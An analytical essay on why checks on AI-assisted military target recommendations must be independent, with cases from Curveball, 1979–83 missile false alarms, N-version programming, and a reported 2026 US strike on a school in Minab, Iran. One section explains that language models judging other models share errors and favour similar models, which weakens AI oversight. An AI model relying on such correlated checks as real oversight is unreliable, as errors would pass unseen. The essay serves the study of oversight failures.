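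Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires planting a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 15 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be about 50 to 90 percent. At one planted error per 50 recommendations, a command that reviewed only 340 recommendations a day, the number of targets struck daily in the Iran war, would reach 20 errors in about three days. An individual analyst would take much longer. The command would also have to ensure that nobody could attack a planted target. A good score would cover only the kinds of error it had planted. For example, reviewers might catch every bus mislabelled as a missile launcher and still miss a database entry four years out of date.

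The evidence on written reasons mostly concerns what they reveal. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and explained any changes. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had missed, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A commander who read "the software pointed out a vehicle I had overlooked, and I can see it" would learn something about the target, whereas "I trust the software" would show that nobody had checked the software's output. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. Analysts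 under pressure may also learn to paste in the same acceptable sentence each time.

He also suggested showing how confident the system is and teaching users how it reasons. But explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI, according to Kahn and colleagues, who draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. According to the same review, the most effective designs get users to question an output and verify it independently. The mammogram system already displayed a heat map of its findings over the image, and the radiologists still made mistakes. Warnings may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

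An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the age of the depot entry. A phrase like "vehicle activity consistent with military logistics" makes the score sound plausible but gives the reviewer nothing specific to check.

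## What makes a second check independent

A second check is independent of the first if whatever made the first one wrong does not also make the second one wrong. An analyst who doubts a database entry listing a site as a depot will get the same answer by looking it up again in that database. Staff can follow every step of a procedure without making an independent check.

Suppose software screens 100,000 people in a city, of whom 1,000 are lawful targets. It flags 900 of the targets and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. The software classifies 99 percent of civilians correctly, yet more than half of the 1,890 people it flags are civilians.

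One reviewer has evidence the software did not use, such as daytime video or reports from people who know the neighbourhood. She removes 80 percent of the false flags and, by mistake, 5 percent of the true ones, which leaves 855 lawful targets and 198 civilians. Another reviewer has only the phone records that the software scored. The software flagged the civilians because their records resemble a fighter's, so they look like fighters to him too. He removes only 20 percent of the false flags, which leaves 792 civilians.

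If he also removes 5 percent of the true flags, the civilian share of his list falls from 52 to 48 percent, while hers is 19 percent civilian. The figures are invented, but they show how two reviews that look identical on a form can produce lists that differ by 594 people.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Let *p* be the share of wrong recommendations that the first check misses, and *q* the share that the second misses. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two checks always miss the same cases. (These letters had other meanings in the first section's inequality.) The share of wrong recommendations that gets past both checks is

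*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The first term multiplies the two probabilities, as is usual for unrelated events. The second adds the errors that both checks miss for some common reason. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, so it holds whatever that reason is.

Suppose each check misses 10 percent of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, only 1 percent of errors get past both checks. If *r* is 0.5, 5.5 percent do. If *r* is 1, 10 percent do, because the second check catches nothing that the first missed. An army that assumed *r* was 0 when it was 0.5 would underestimate the surviving errors by a factor of more than five.

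A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice if their misses are unrelated to those of the first check. Such a reviewer who misses half of all errors brings the joint miss rate down to 5 percent, slightly better than one who misses only 10 percent but has an *r* of 0.5. A resident of the town who is often wrong about trucks may therefore help more than a second expert looking at the same pictures.

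When errors are rare, even a small correlation greatly weakens a second check. Suppose that, in the city example, either reviewer would mistake a fifth of the 99,000 civilians for fighters if he judged them all without the software. The reviewer with separate evidence has an *r* of zero. The other reviewer's *r* is only about 0.15, but he lets through four times as many civilians.

Counting how often two checks agree is a poor way to find *r*. Two unrelated checks that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, in 82 percent of cases. If *r* is 0.5, that figure rises to 91 percent. A commander might find the higher figure reassuring, but it rises because the checks fail on the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that researchers first used to compare image classifiers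 with people. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides the result by the largest value it could have. In this example, that is 9 points out of a possible 18, or 0.5, the same as *r*. The calculation requires cases whose right answers the army already knows, such as planted errors.

### What two checks can share

A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several checks at once. The stale entry for the sheds defeated the checks by the analyst, the validation board and the lawyer. Accounts of the Minab school strike also mention a stale entry. Checks can share other elements besides data, and each shared element needs its own test.

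| What both checks may share | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Data | Trace each source back to the person or sensor that first observed the fact. Count sources that lead back to the same observation as one. |
| Method | Run both checks on cases with known answers and compare which cases they get wrong. |
| People | Hide the first verdict from the reviewer in some cases and see whether disagreement rises. |
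| Incentives | Find out what happened to the last few reviewers who rejected a target. |
| Chain of command | Ask whether the officer who wants the strike can overrule, reassign or promote the reviewer. |

A check can pass some of these tests and fail others. If another agency's staff review the sheds under their own director but use the same database, they pass the tests for people and command but fail the test for data, which is the only one that matters for the sheds.

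No two checks are fully independent, because they share at least a definition of what to look for. If that definition is too broad, as it was in the case of the water-office clerk on the armed group's payroll, checking separate sources will only confirm the mistake.

### One informant, many speakers

Source diversity means that the sources supporting a conclusion do not derive from one another. Suppose an analyst reads the old entry and reports that the sheds are a depot. An allied service copies this into its own summary, which then reaches the analyst's headquarters and looks like independent confirmation. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. The entry, the report and the summary all rest on one observation made four years ago.

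Counting copies of one report as independent evidence can make staff far too confident. Suppose they start with a 20 percent belief that a site is a depot, and a report of a depot is four times as likely if the site is one as if it is not. The first report should raise their belief to 50 percent, a second independent report to 80 percent, and a third to 94 percent. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, their belief should stay at 50 percent. Software that merges many feeds, as Maven does, could make copies harder to recognise unless it records where each item came from.

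Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a single informant was behind a claim that seemed to have much wider support. An Iraqi code-named Curveball arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999 and contacted German intelligence, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. He said Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* recounts that President Bush cited the laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and that other world leaders repeated the charge. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's "eyewitness" account to the UN Security Council. People who heard these speakers may have thought several sources agreed, but Curveball was lying and the laboratories did not exist.

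Each more senior speaker made the claim sound firmer without adding an observation, so it could gain credibility without travelling in a full circle. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that the presidential commission that examined the failure called reliance on the informant Curveball the "primary reason" that US agencies misjudged Iraq's biological weapons programmes. He also influenced assessments of matters about which he claimed no inside knowledge, so conclusions that looked separate could share his errors. The commission also faulted the Pentagon's human-intelligence service for not even trying to validate his reports, according to findings reproduced by OnTheIssues.

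One check does seem to have had its own people and method. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* points to a cryptic passage in the commission's report, which says that US contractors replicated the Iraqi design and found that "it works". It is unclear exactly what they built. But a working copy shows only that such a laboratory is possible, not that the source told the truth, because a competent liar would also describe a laboratory that could work. Measuring the sheds to see whether army trucks would fit inside would be a similar check. It would be independent of the database but would not show who uses the sheds now.

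Other people had evidence against Curveball. A CIA analyst who was in Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003 reported serious doubts about him, which proved correct. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), the agency removed two analysts from their positions for "causing waves" over his reliability. The commission nevertheless found no evidence that anyone had politicised the intelligence. These doubts came too late to prevent the invasion, but colleagues who saw the removals had a reason to keep quiet about their own. Separate evidence is of little use to a commander if the people who hold it expect to lose their jobs for reporting it.

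### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

Missile warning is the best-known case of armed forces building two independent sources into a system before they needed them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes the American system. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if it was fired from a submarine and several minutes later if it was fired from the Soviet Union. Engineers call this dual phenomenology, because the two sensors respond to different physical effects.

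The method works because few things fool both sensors. Sunlight can look like a rocket flame to an infrared sensor, but it does not return a radar echo. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that in 1960, before the satellites existed, echoes from the moon triggered an attack report from a radar in Greenland. The moon would not look like a rocket flame to a satellite.

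On November 9, 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter explaining how staff had recognised the mistake. Satellite and radar data also went directly to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon. Within a minute, officers there saw that the sensors were working normally and had detected no attack. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

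By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown stressed that nobody had put any nuclear forces on higher alert.

In 1980 a computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused false alarms of a missile attack. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, to show that the line was working. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. The sensors were independent of each other, but NORAD sent all the results of its analysis through the device that contained this chip.

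According to Hart and Goldwater, staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. They had three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern that an attack would produce, and the screens at different posts disagreed. They had the last two reasons only by luck, because if the fault had put the same plausible number on every screen, only the sensor data would have shown that it was false.

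*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives a minute-by-minute account of a false alarm in which bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert took 33 minutes to end, although NORAD had reported several times that there was no attack. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, crews started their engines again. The paper attributes the reaction to procedure, since the operators had direct sensor data but still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. It adds that if an AI had produced the screen, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI reached its assessment.

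Before the June alarms, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Afterward, new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's message first. NORAD also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which it previously could not see.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had corrected the machine before anyone did anything irrevocable. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have gone much worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed a cheap chip for design faults. Hart and Goldwater's own list gives him some support. Four alarms reached the second of three levels of emergency conference in 1979 and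 the first half of 1980. One came from a falling rocket body, one from a Soviet training launch, and two from faults in computers and communications.

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983, was harder to check. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the sun, the satellite and high clouds over a missile base in Montana had lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight at the satellite. Ground radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes later. Petrov distrusted the new satellites, and the radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. But he judged the alarm false mainly because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles.

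His reasoning was a separate check of a kind, since it relied on his understanding of American strategy and not on the satellite. But it was fragile, because if more clouds had reflected sunlight, the number of missiles reported might have matched his idea of a real attack. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, to view the American missile fields from two very different angles.

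Both satellites relied on the same sensor physics, since they detected infrared light, but they were independent for this error because clouds that reflect sunlight towards one satellite do not reflect it towards the other. A second satellite beside the first would have seen the same reflection. An army therefore has to decide which error it is worried about before it can say whether two sources are independent. For example, a second drone with the same camera model is an independent check against a broken lens, but not against mistaking fruit trucks for army trucks at night.

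Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the people who interpret the warning and judge whether an attack is under way be separate from those responsible for the response. The officials they questioned agreed, because both tasks would fall in the same few minutes and require different judgements. The senators acknowledged that there had been little or no formal study of the question, so the recommendation rests on expert opinion. In a targeting cell, the officer who confirms what the sheds are would similarly be outside the command that needs them struck.

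### Separate programmers, the same mistakes

Using separate people seems like an easy way to get different errors. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and the computer accepts the answer most of the programs give. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

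John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two computer scientists, tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more.

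Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were unrelated. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong answers in close cases because the computer rounds its numbers. To test whether three points lay on a line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.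 One of their explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who have never met make the same mistakes there.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they acknowledge that they tested only one small problem and that most of the programmers had little professional experience. They conclude that several versions may be less reliable together than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, but not that they are useless. A University of Washington lecture describes the likely benefit as additive, not multiplicative. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence.

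Some targets are similarly hard to identify. The lorries that look most like army trucks will fool many analysts, even if the analysts work separately. The West Point cadets often made the same wrong identification as the machine before seeing its advice. Separate reviewers remove errors caused by one person's fatigue or carelessness, but a case that is hard for everyone needs a different view of the target.

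### A second opinion from another model

Writing many versions of a program was expensive in 1986. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap enough for people to start experimenting again. Having a second model review the first one's output is just as cheap. Since competing companies build these models, one might expect them to make different mistakes.

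Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used two datasets, one with answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions and the other from 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the first set and 60 percent in the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Shared errors were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their makers and designs differed. An army that buys the two most accurate models available may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors.

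Goel and colleagues also find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. All nine models they used as judges favoured models whose errors resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the Llama model did better, with 51 percent correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

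Adding more models does not necessarily make a check independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

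These were exam questions, and none of the studies tested target recommendations. The figures of 42, 60 and 87 percent show how often models that had failed gave the same wrong answer, which is different from *r*. If the only labels are "depot" and "not a depot", two wrong answers are always the same, so an army would need to know how often both models fail on the same building. Until it has measured that, it has little reason to count a second model's agreement as separate confirmation. The second model is more likely to help if it works from daytime pictures that the first one didn't have.

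### What more sources cost in missed targets

Requiring more sources to agree means missing more real targets. If each source recognises 90 percent of real targets and an army attacks only when two unrelated sources both confirm one, it can attack 81 percent of them. Requiring three sources lowers that to 73 percent. An enemy who learns the rule has to hide from only one of the sources. For example, a launcher crew can defeat a rule that requires both a phone signal and a photograph by leaving its phones at home.

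Second checks do cause an army to miss some real targets, but this objection is stronger against checks that are not independent. In the city example, each reviewer mistakenly removed 45 real targets from the target list. The reviewer with separate evidence also removed 792 civilians, or about 18 for each real target lost, while the reviewer with the same records as the software removed 198, or about four. An army worried about missed targets should first drop the checks that use the same data as the software.

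It also matters whether the rule requires the second source to confirm the target, or only requires someone to consult that source and stop if it contradicts the first. The weaker rule loses fewer targets, but staff then have to know how to interpret a source that detects nothing. In 1979 the lack of detections by satellites and radars was strong evidence that no mass attack was under way, because staff knew that the sensors were working and would have detected one. But the absence of fruit pickers from night-time pictures of the sheds is no evidence that the place is military.

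Armed forces already set the standard of proof according to the action that will follow. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command. The system that warns of an attack on North America, where a false report could contribute to a nuclear war, relies on both infrared and radar. The system that warns of short-range missiles fired at troops abroad puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Its warnings mainly help troops protect themselves, so a false one may only send them to a shelter for some time. Hayes warns that the two systems share satellites and ground stations, so one fault could still affect both.

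The early stages of warning can then respond to weak evidence, as long as the later ones require stronger evidence. The American system held 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, about seven a day, because its sensors were set to miss as few launches as possible. Only four alarms in that time reached the second level. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines on doubtful data because the aircraft would have very few minutes to escape a real attack, and because sending them on a nuclear mission would take many more steps. An army could likewise keep a drone over the sheds based on one source, but require a second, unrelated source before bombing them.

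A second source is not always available. If one camera sees a launcher for 40 seconds and nothing else is in range, the army must either fire on that camera's evidence alone or let the launcher go. Which is worse depends on what the missile would hit and who is standing near the vehicle. When a second source is available, consulting it can be quick. Staff recognized the 1979 missile alarm as false within minutes because engineers had connected the sensors to the command posts years earlier. Armies could also prepare some sources for checking targets in advance, such as recent daytime images of a town, public maps, and the telephone numbers of people who know the place.

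## How the checks failed before the Minab school strike

US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. Daytime satellite pictures, available for years, showed a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But the US military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force, which had a naval base next door. Staff had several chances to notice the mistake before the attack.

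### Who has said what

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not disclosed its findings by late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The fullest account so far is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who said they could share only some of what they knew. CNN's reporting, including Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* from July, also relies on anonymous sources.

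Other outlets have repeated these accounts many times. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* mostly retells Bloomberg's account, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) retells CNN's, so neither is independent confirmation. Anonymous officials may also want to shift blame to another office. The officials' central claim, that the military used outdated intelligence, has better support because anyone can check it against commercial satellite images.

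The number of dead is disputed. The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The investigative outlet Drop Site News, which interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers, also reports at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026). Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

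Some Iranian figures are higher. Cohen, citing state media, gives a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, but Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives 168 as the total death toll. One of them has probably misread the number. Iranian authorities earlier told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch. The prosecutor's count is the easiest to check because it counts pupils, teachers, parents and others separately.

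### A school in the record of a base

The old classification may have been right when it was first entered. The New Arab reports that satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound, while pictures from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The Los Angeles Times reports that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017, and describes a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls and rows marked out for assembly. An Al Jazeera analysis, cited in New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls Elementary School in Iran*, found that the school had been separate since 2016, with no access from military checkpoints.

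The father of one of the dead pupils asked in an interview published by ABC Color how a country with the best satellites could have attacked the school. Satellites had recorded changes to the site. An American intelligence analyst noticed them as early as 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which targeting staff use. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same episode.

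The analyst's check was independent of the old classification because it used new pictures. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst identified a school or only noted new walls. If the people choosing targets had seen even a note about walls, they would have had good reason to look at the site again.

According to Human Rights Watch's summary of a New York Times report, the preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Calculating the position more carefully would not have prevented the mistake, because the building at that position was a school.

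### The warnings

The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN's sources. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

A warning based on an entry's age does not depend on whether the entry is correct, so the old classification could not have made it wrong. But such a warning can only prompt somebody to check the entry, and commanders could come to ignore it. If half the entries on a list carry the same warning, it no longer helps a commander identify the most doubtful targets. The number of first-day targets that had warnings is not public.

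If CNN's sources are right, this is strong evidence that existing procedure and a responsible commander are not enough. The procedure included a prompt that could have exposed the error, but the commanders had the authority to ignore it. A defender can say that they broke with the procedure and that it should be enforced, but that requires someone other than the commander who wants the target to be able to enforce it.

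The officials who spoke to Bloomberg place less weight on any one decision and describe an accumulation of smaller failures, including misplaced confidence in software. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this.

An analyst who expects the software to flag outdated entries will treat the lack of a flag as evidence that an entry is current. Suppose 5 percent of the entries on a target list are out of date. If the software flags nine in ten of those and no others, an unflagged entry has only about a 0.5 percent chance of being out of date. If the software does not check for outdated entries, the chance is still 5 percent. An analyst who wrongly believes that it does check will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten, even if the software displays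 nothing false about the site.

How this fits with CNN's account is also unclear. Staff had some reason to expect the alerts if they appeared in Maven, but people who worked mainly in Maven might never have seen them if they appeared only in another database. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing what each officer's screen showed.

### The team that did not see the site

After the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams of specialists in civilian harm mitigation. These teams map civilian life around a proposed target, assess whether civilians are likely to be present, and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that their review was never mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

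Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told the Los Angeles Times that he had reduced the staff of several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials attributed this partly to a lack of staff and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Restoring the nine lost posts alone might not have been enough, because the larger team could also have been left out.

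It is also uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. A specialist who began with the old database entry and asked only who lived nearby might have counted the school as part of the base. One who mapped the town from current pictures and public sources would have had a good chance of finding it, since it operated openly and had some 400 pupils. The officials' accounts suggest that dismantling the teams removed a possible safeguard, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that the investigation should consider whether doing so had helped make the attack possible.

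### Which checks shared the error

Military lawyers normally review a target, but nobody has published what they saw in this case. It is also not public whether the school was on the no-strike list. Lawfare notes that failing to keep such lists up to date could breach the law of war. A list helps in a case like this only if its compilers use sources other than the target database, because otherwise they will leave off a school that the database records as a base.

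Because the US used Tomahawk cruise missiles, there was also no aircrew to make a last check. A crew flying over the school on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are open, might have seen children and turned back.

| Check | Could the old classification mislead it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's look at new pictures, 2019 | No | The remarks stayed in a separate system |
| Warnings about old intelligence | No | Commanders reportedly bypassed them |
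| Coordinates for the strike | Yes | Officers used the outdated data |
| Target list in Maven | Yes | The site emerged as a first-day target |
| Civilian harm review | Less likely, if staff used current sources | Nobody did it |
| Legal review | Yes, if lawyers saw only the target folder | Not public |
| No-strike list | Yes, if its compilers used the same database | Not public |

The military had independent evidence besides the bad data. An analyst had seen the changes, and the warnings gave staff a reason to look for them. But there was no route from the analyst to the main database, and no rule kept a target with an outdated entry off the list until someone had looked again. Having more reviewers read the same target folder would not have fixed either problem.

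### What part AI played

The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day of the attack on Iran, according to people involved in the investigation. Staff used to need hours to prepare such lists, but the same people told Bloomberg that before the attack, much of this work took only several minutes with Maven.

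Officials involved in the inquiry also said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Sources who spoke to the news site Semafor, however, blamed people and not AI. Both accounts could be true, since people can be at fault for relying too much on a tool. The two groups of sources may disagree more about what to blame than about what happened.

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson added that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that staff who use such tools often come to understand the tools in ways that differ from the contract.

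Palantir's answer may be correct about the contract, but it doesn't settle the question of cause. Faultless software can still make people less careful, especially if they think it performs a check that it doesn't. Palantir has since added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests the company could have built such a check earlier, though not that it had promised one. Blaming AI is convenient for the Pentagon, because "over-reliance" by unnamed staff sounds less serious than commanders bypassing warnings.

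Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Iran. On November 24 its envoy told the UN Security Council that published reports confirmed that the US had used Maven and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to identify and prioritise targets and provide coordinates on the day of the strike. Iran is a party to the war, and its claim concerns that day's operations as a whole. According to the New York Times report on the preliminary inquiry, the school's coordinates came from officers using old data. The officers could have used software to do this, but that would not mean a model had chosen the school.

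The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, but this does not explain what influenced the decision. The Pentagon has not published how highly Maven ranked the site, whether the display showed how old the entry was, or whether any model examined pictures of the school.

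It is hard to know whether the school would have been struck without the software. Staff compiling targets by hand might well have chosen it too, because the Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list of priorities and they would have found the same wrong entry in the same database. AI changed the outcome only if it discouraged someone from checking the target again, or if its speed led the command to take on more targets than its staff could examine.

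Some evidence supports the first of these, since staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. The second is plausible, but the administration demanded an enormous first attack, and the software did not require anyone to meet that demand with so few checks. Minab is therefore weak evidence for halting AI target recommendations, because a halt would have left the old entry and the pressure for targets in place. It is better evidence for requiring someone to consult a current source, whether a person or an AI proposed the target.

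### Whether there was time

The officials say that in the final days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalize targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

If each check took half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours. Finishing in one day would have required 63 people on eight-hour shifts, with about 21 working at any time. Over the five days before the war, 13 people working eight hours a day could have done it.

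Half an hour is an assumption. It is probably more than enough time to notice a football pitch, but other targets would be much harder to check. If the average were three hours, the review would take 3,000 hours, or 75 people working eight hours a day for five days. That is a serious demand on a headquarters preparing for war, though the Iraq war's targeting cell had more than 2,000 people.

The staff could also have started with the entries that carried warnings. If 300 of the 1,000 did, for example, checking each for half an hour would have taken 150 hours, or four people working for five days. Giving every target half an hour would have taken the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian harm team 63 working days, and the original team of ten just over six.

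The commanders have a reasonable defense for why the school's database entry was still wrong in February. The database contained many more places than the US eventually struck. Analysts could not update all of the information before the attacks began, according to The New Arab, and nobody knew far in advance which entries would matter. But once the site was on a list of about 1,000 recommended targets, analysts had far fewer entries to check.

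The other reply is that some targets appear only after the fighting starts, or are worth attacking only at the start. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and soldiers might leave their buildings after the first explosion. If the site had been a barracks, the US could have lost much of its advantage by delaying the strike for a day. That is a good reason to check targets before the first day, when looking at a satellite picture would not have alerted anyone.

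The US and Israel chose when to begin the war, and the Minab school was in a fixed location. If the commanders could not check the building in time, they could have left it off the target list and still attacked the rest of the base. The claim that there was no time therefore does not hold for this target. The commanders lacked either enough people to check it or the willingness to wait for them.

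### The findings so far, and the American response

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran similarly found that the US had not taken every feasible step to confirm that it was attacking a military target, according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack amounted to a war crime. It also determined that the school was "the intended point of impact", as Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports. If so, the error was in choosing the building as a target, not in missiles straying from the base.

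The finding on verification is persuasive if commanders did bypass warnings about old data, since they then had a reason and a practical way to check again. The finding on war crimes needs more evidence. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and guilt would depend on what each person knew. An officer who overrode the warning is in a different legal position from one who later received a target folder with no apparent problems.

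Some lawyers object to outsiders judging the strike. A response published by Just Security, an online law journal, criticises an earlier letter for concluding that the attack was probably unlawful without referring to the "operational context and targeting rationale". Context matters because what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but the Pentagon has kept the records that would show the context from the public. Outsiders can only judge the evidence they have, and officials' accounts of the context are not reassuring.

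The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran without offering evidence, according to WBOI. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". The leaked accounts describe people who believed they were attacking a military site and had not checked properly, not people who meant to attack civilians.

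Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams. Pictures of walls and separate entrances are evidence against this description. Being next to an active base would not have made the school a lawful target, and the attackers would have had to count the children as civilians when deciding whether to strike the base.

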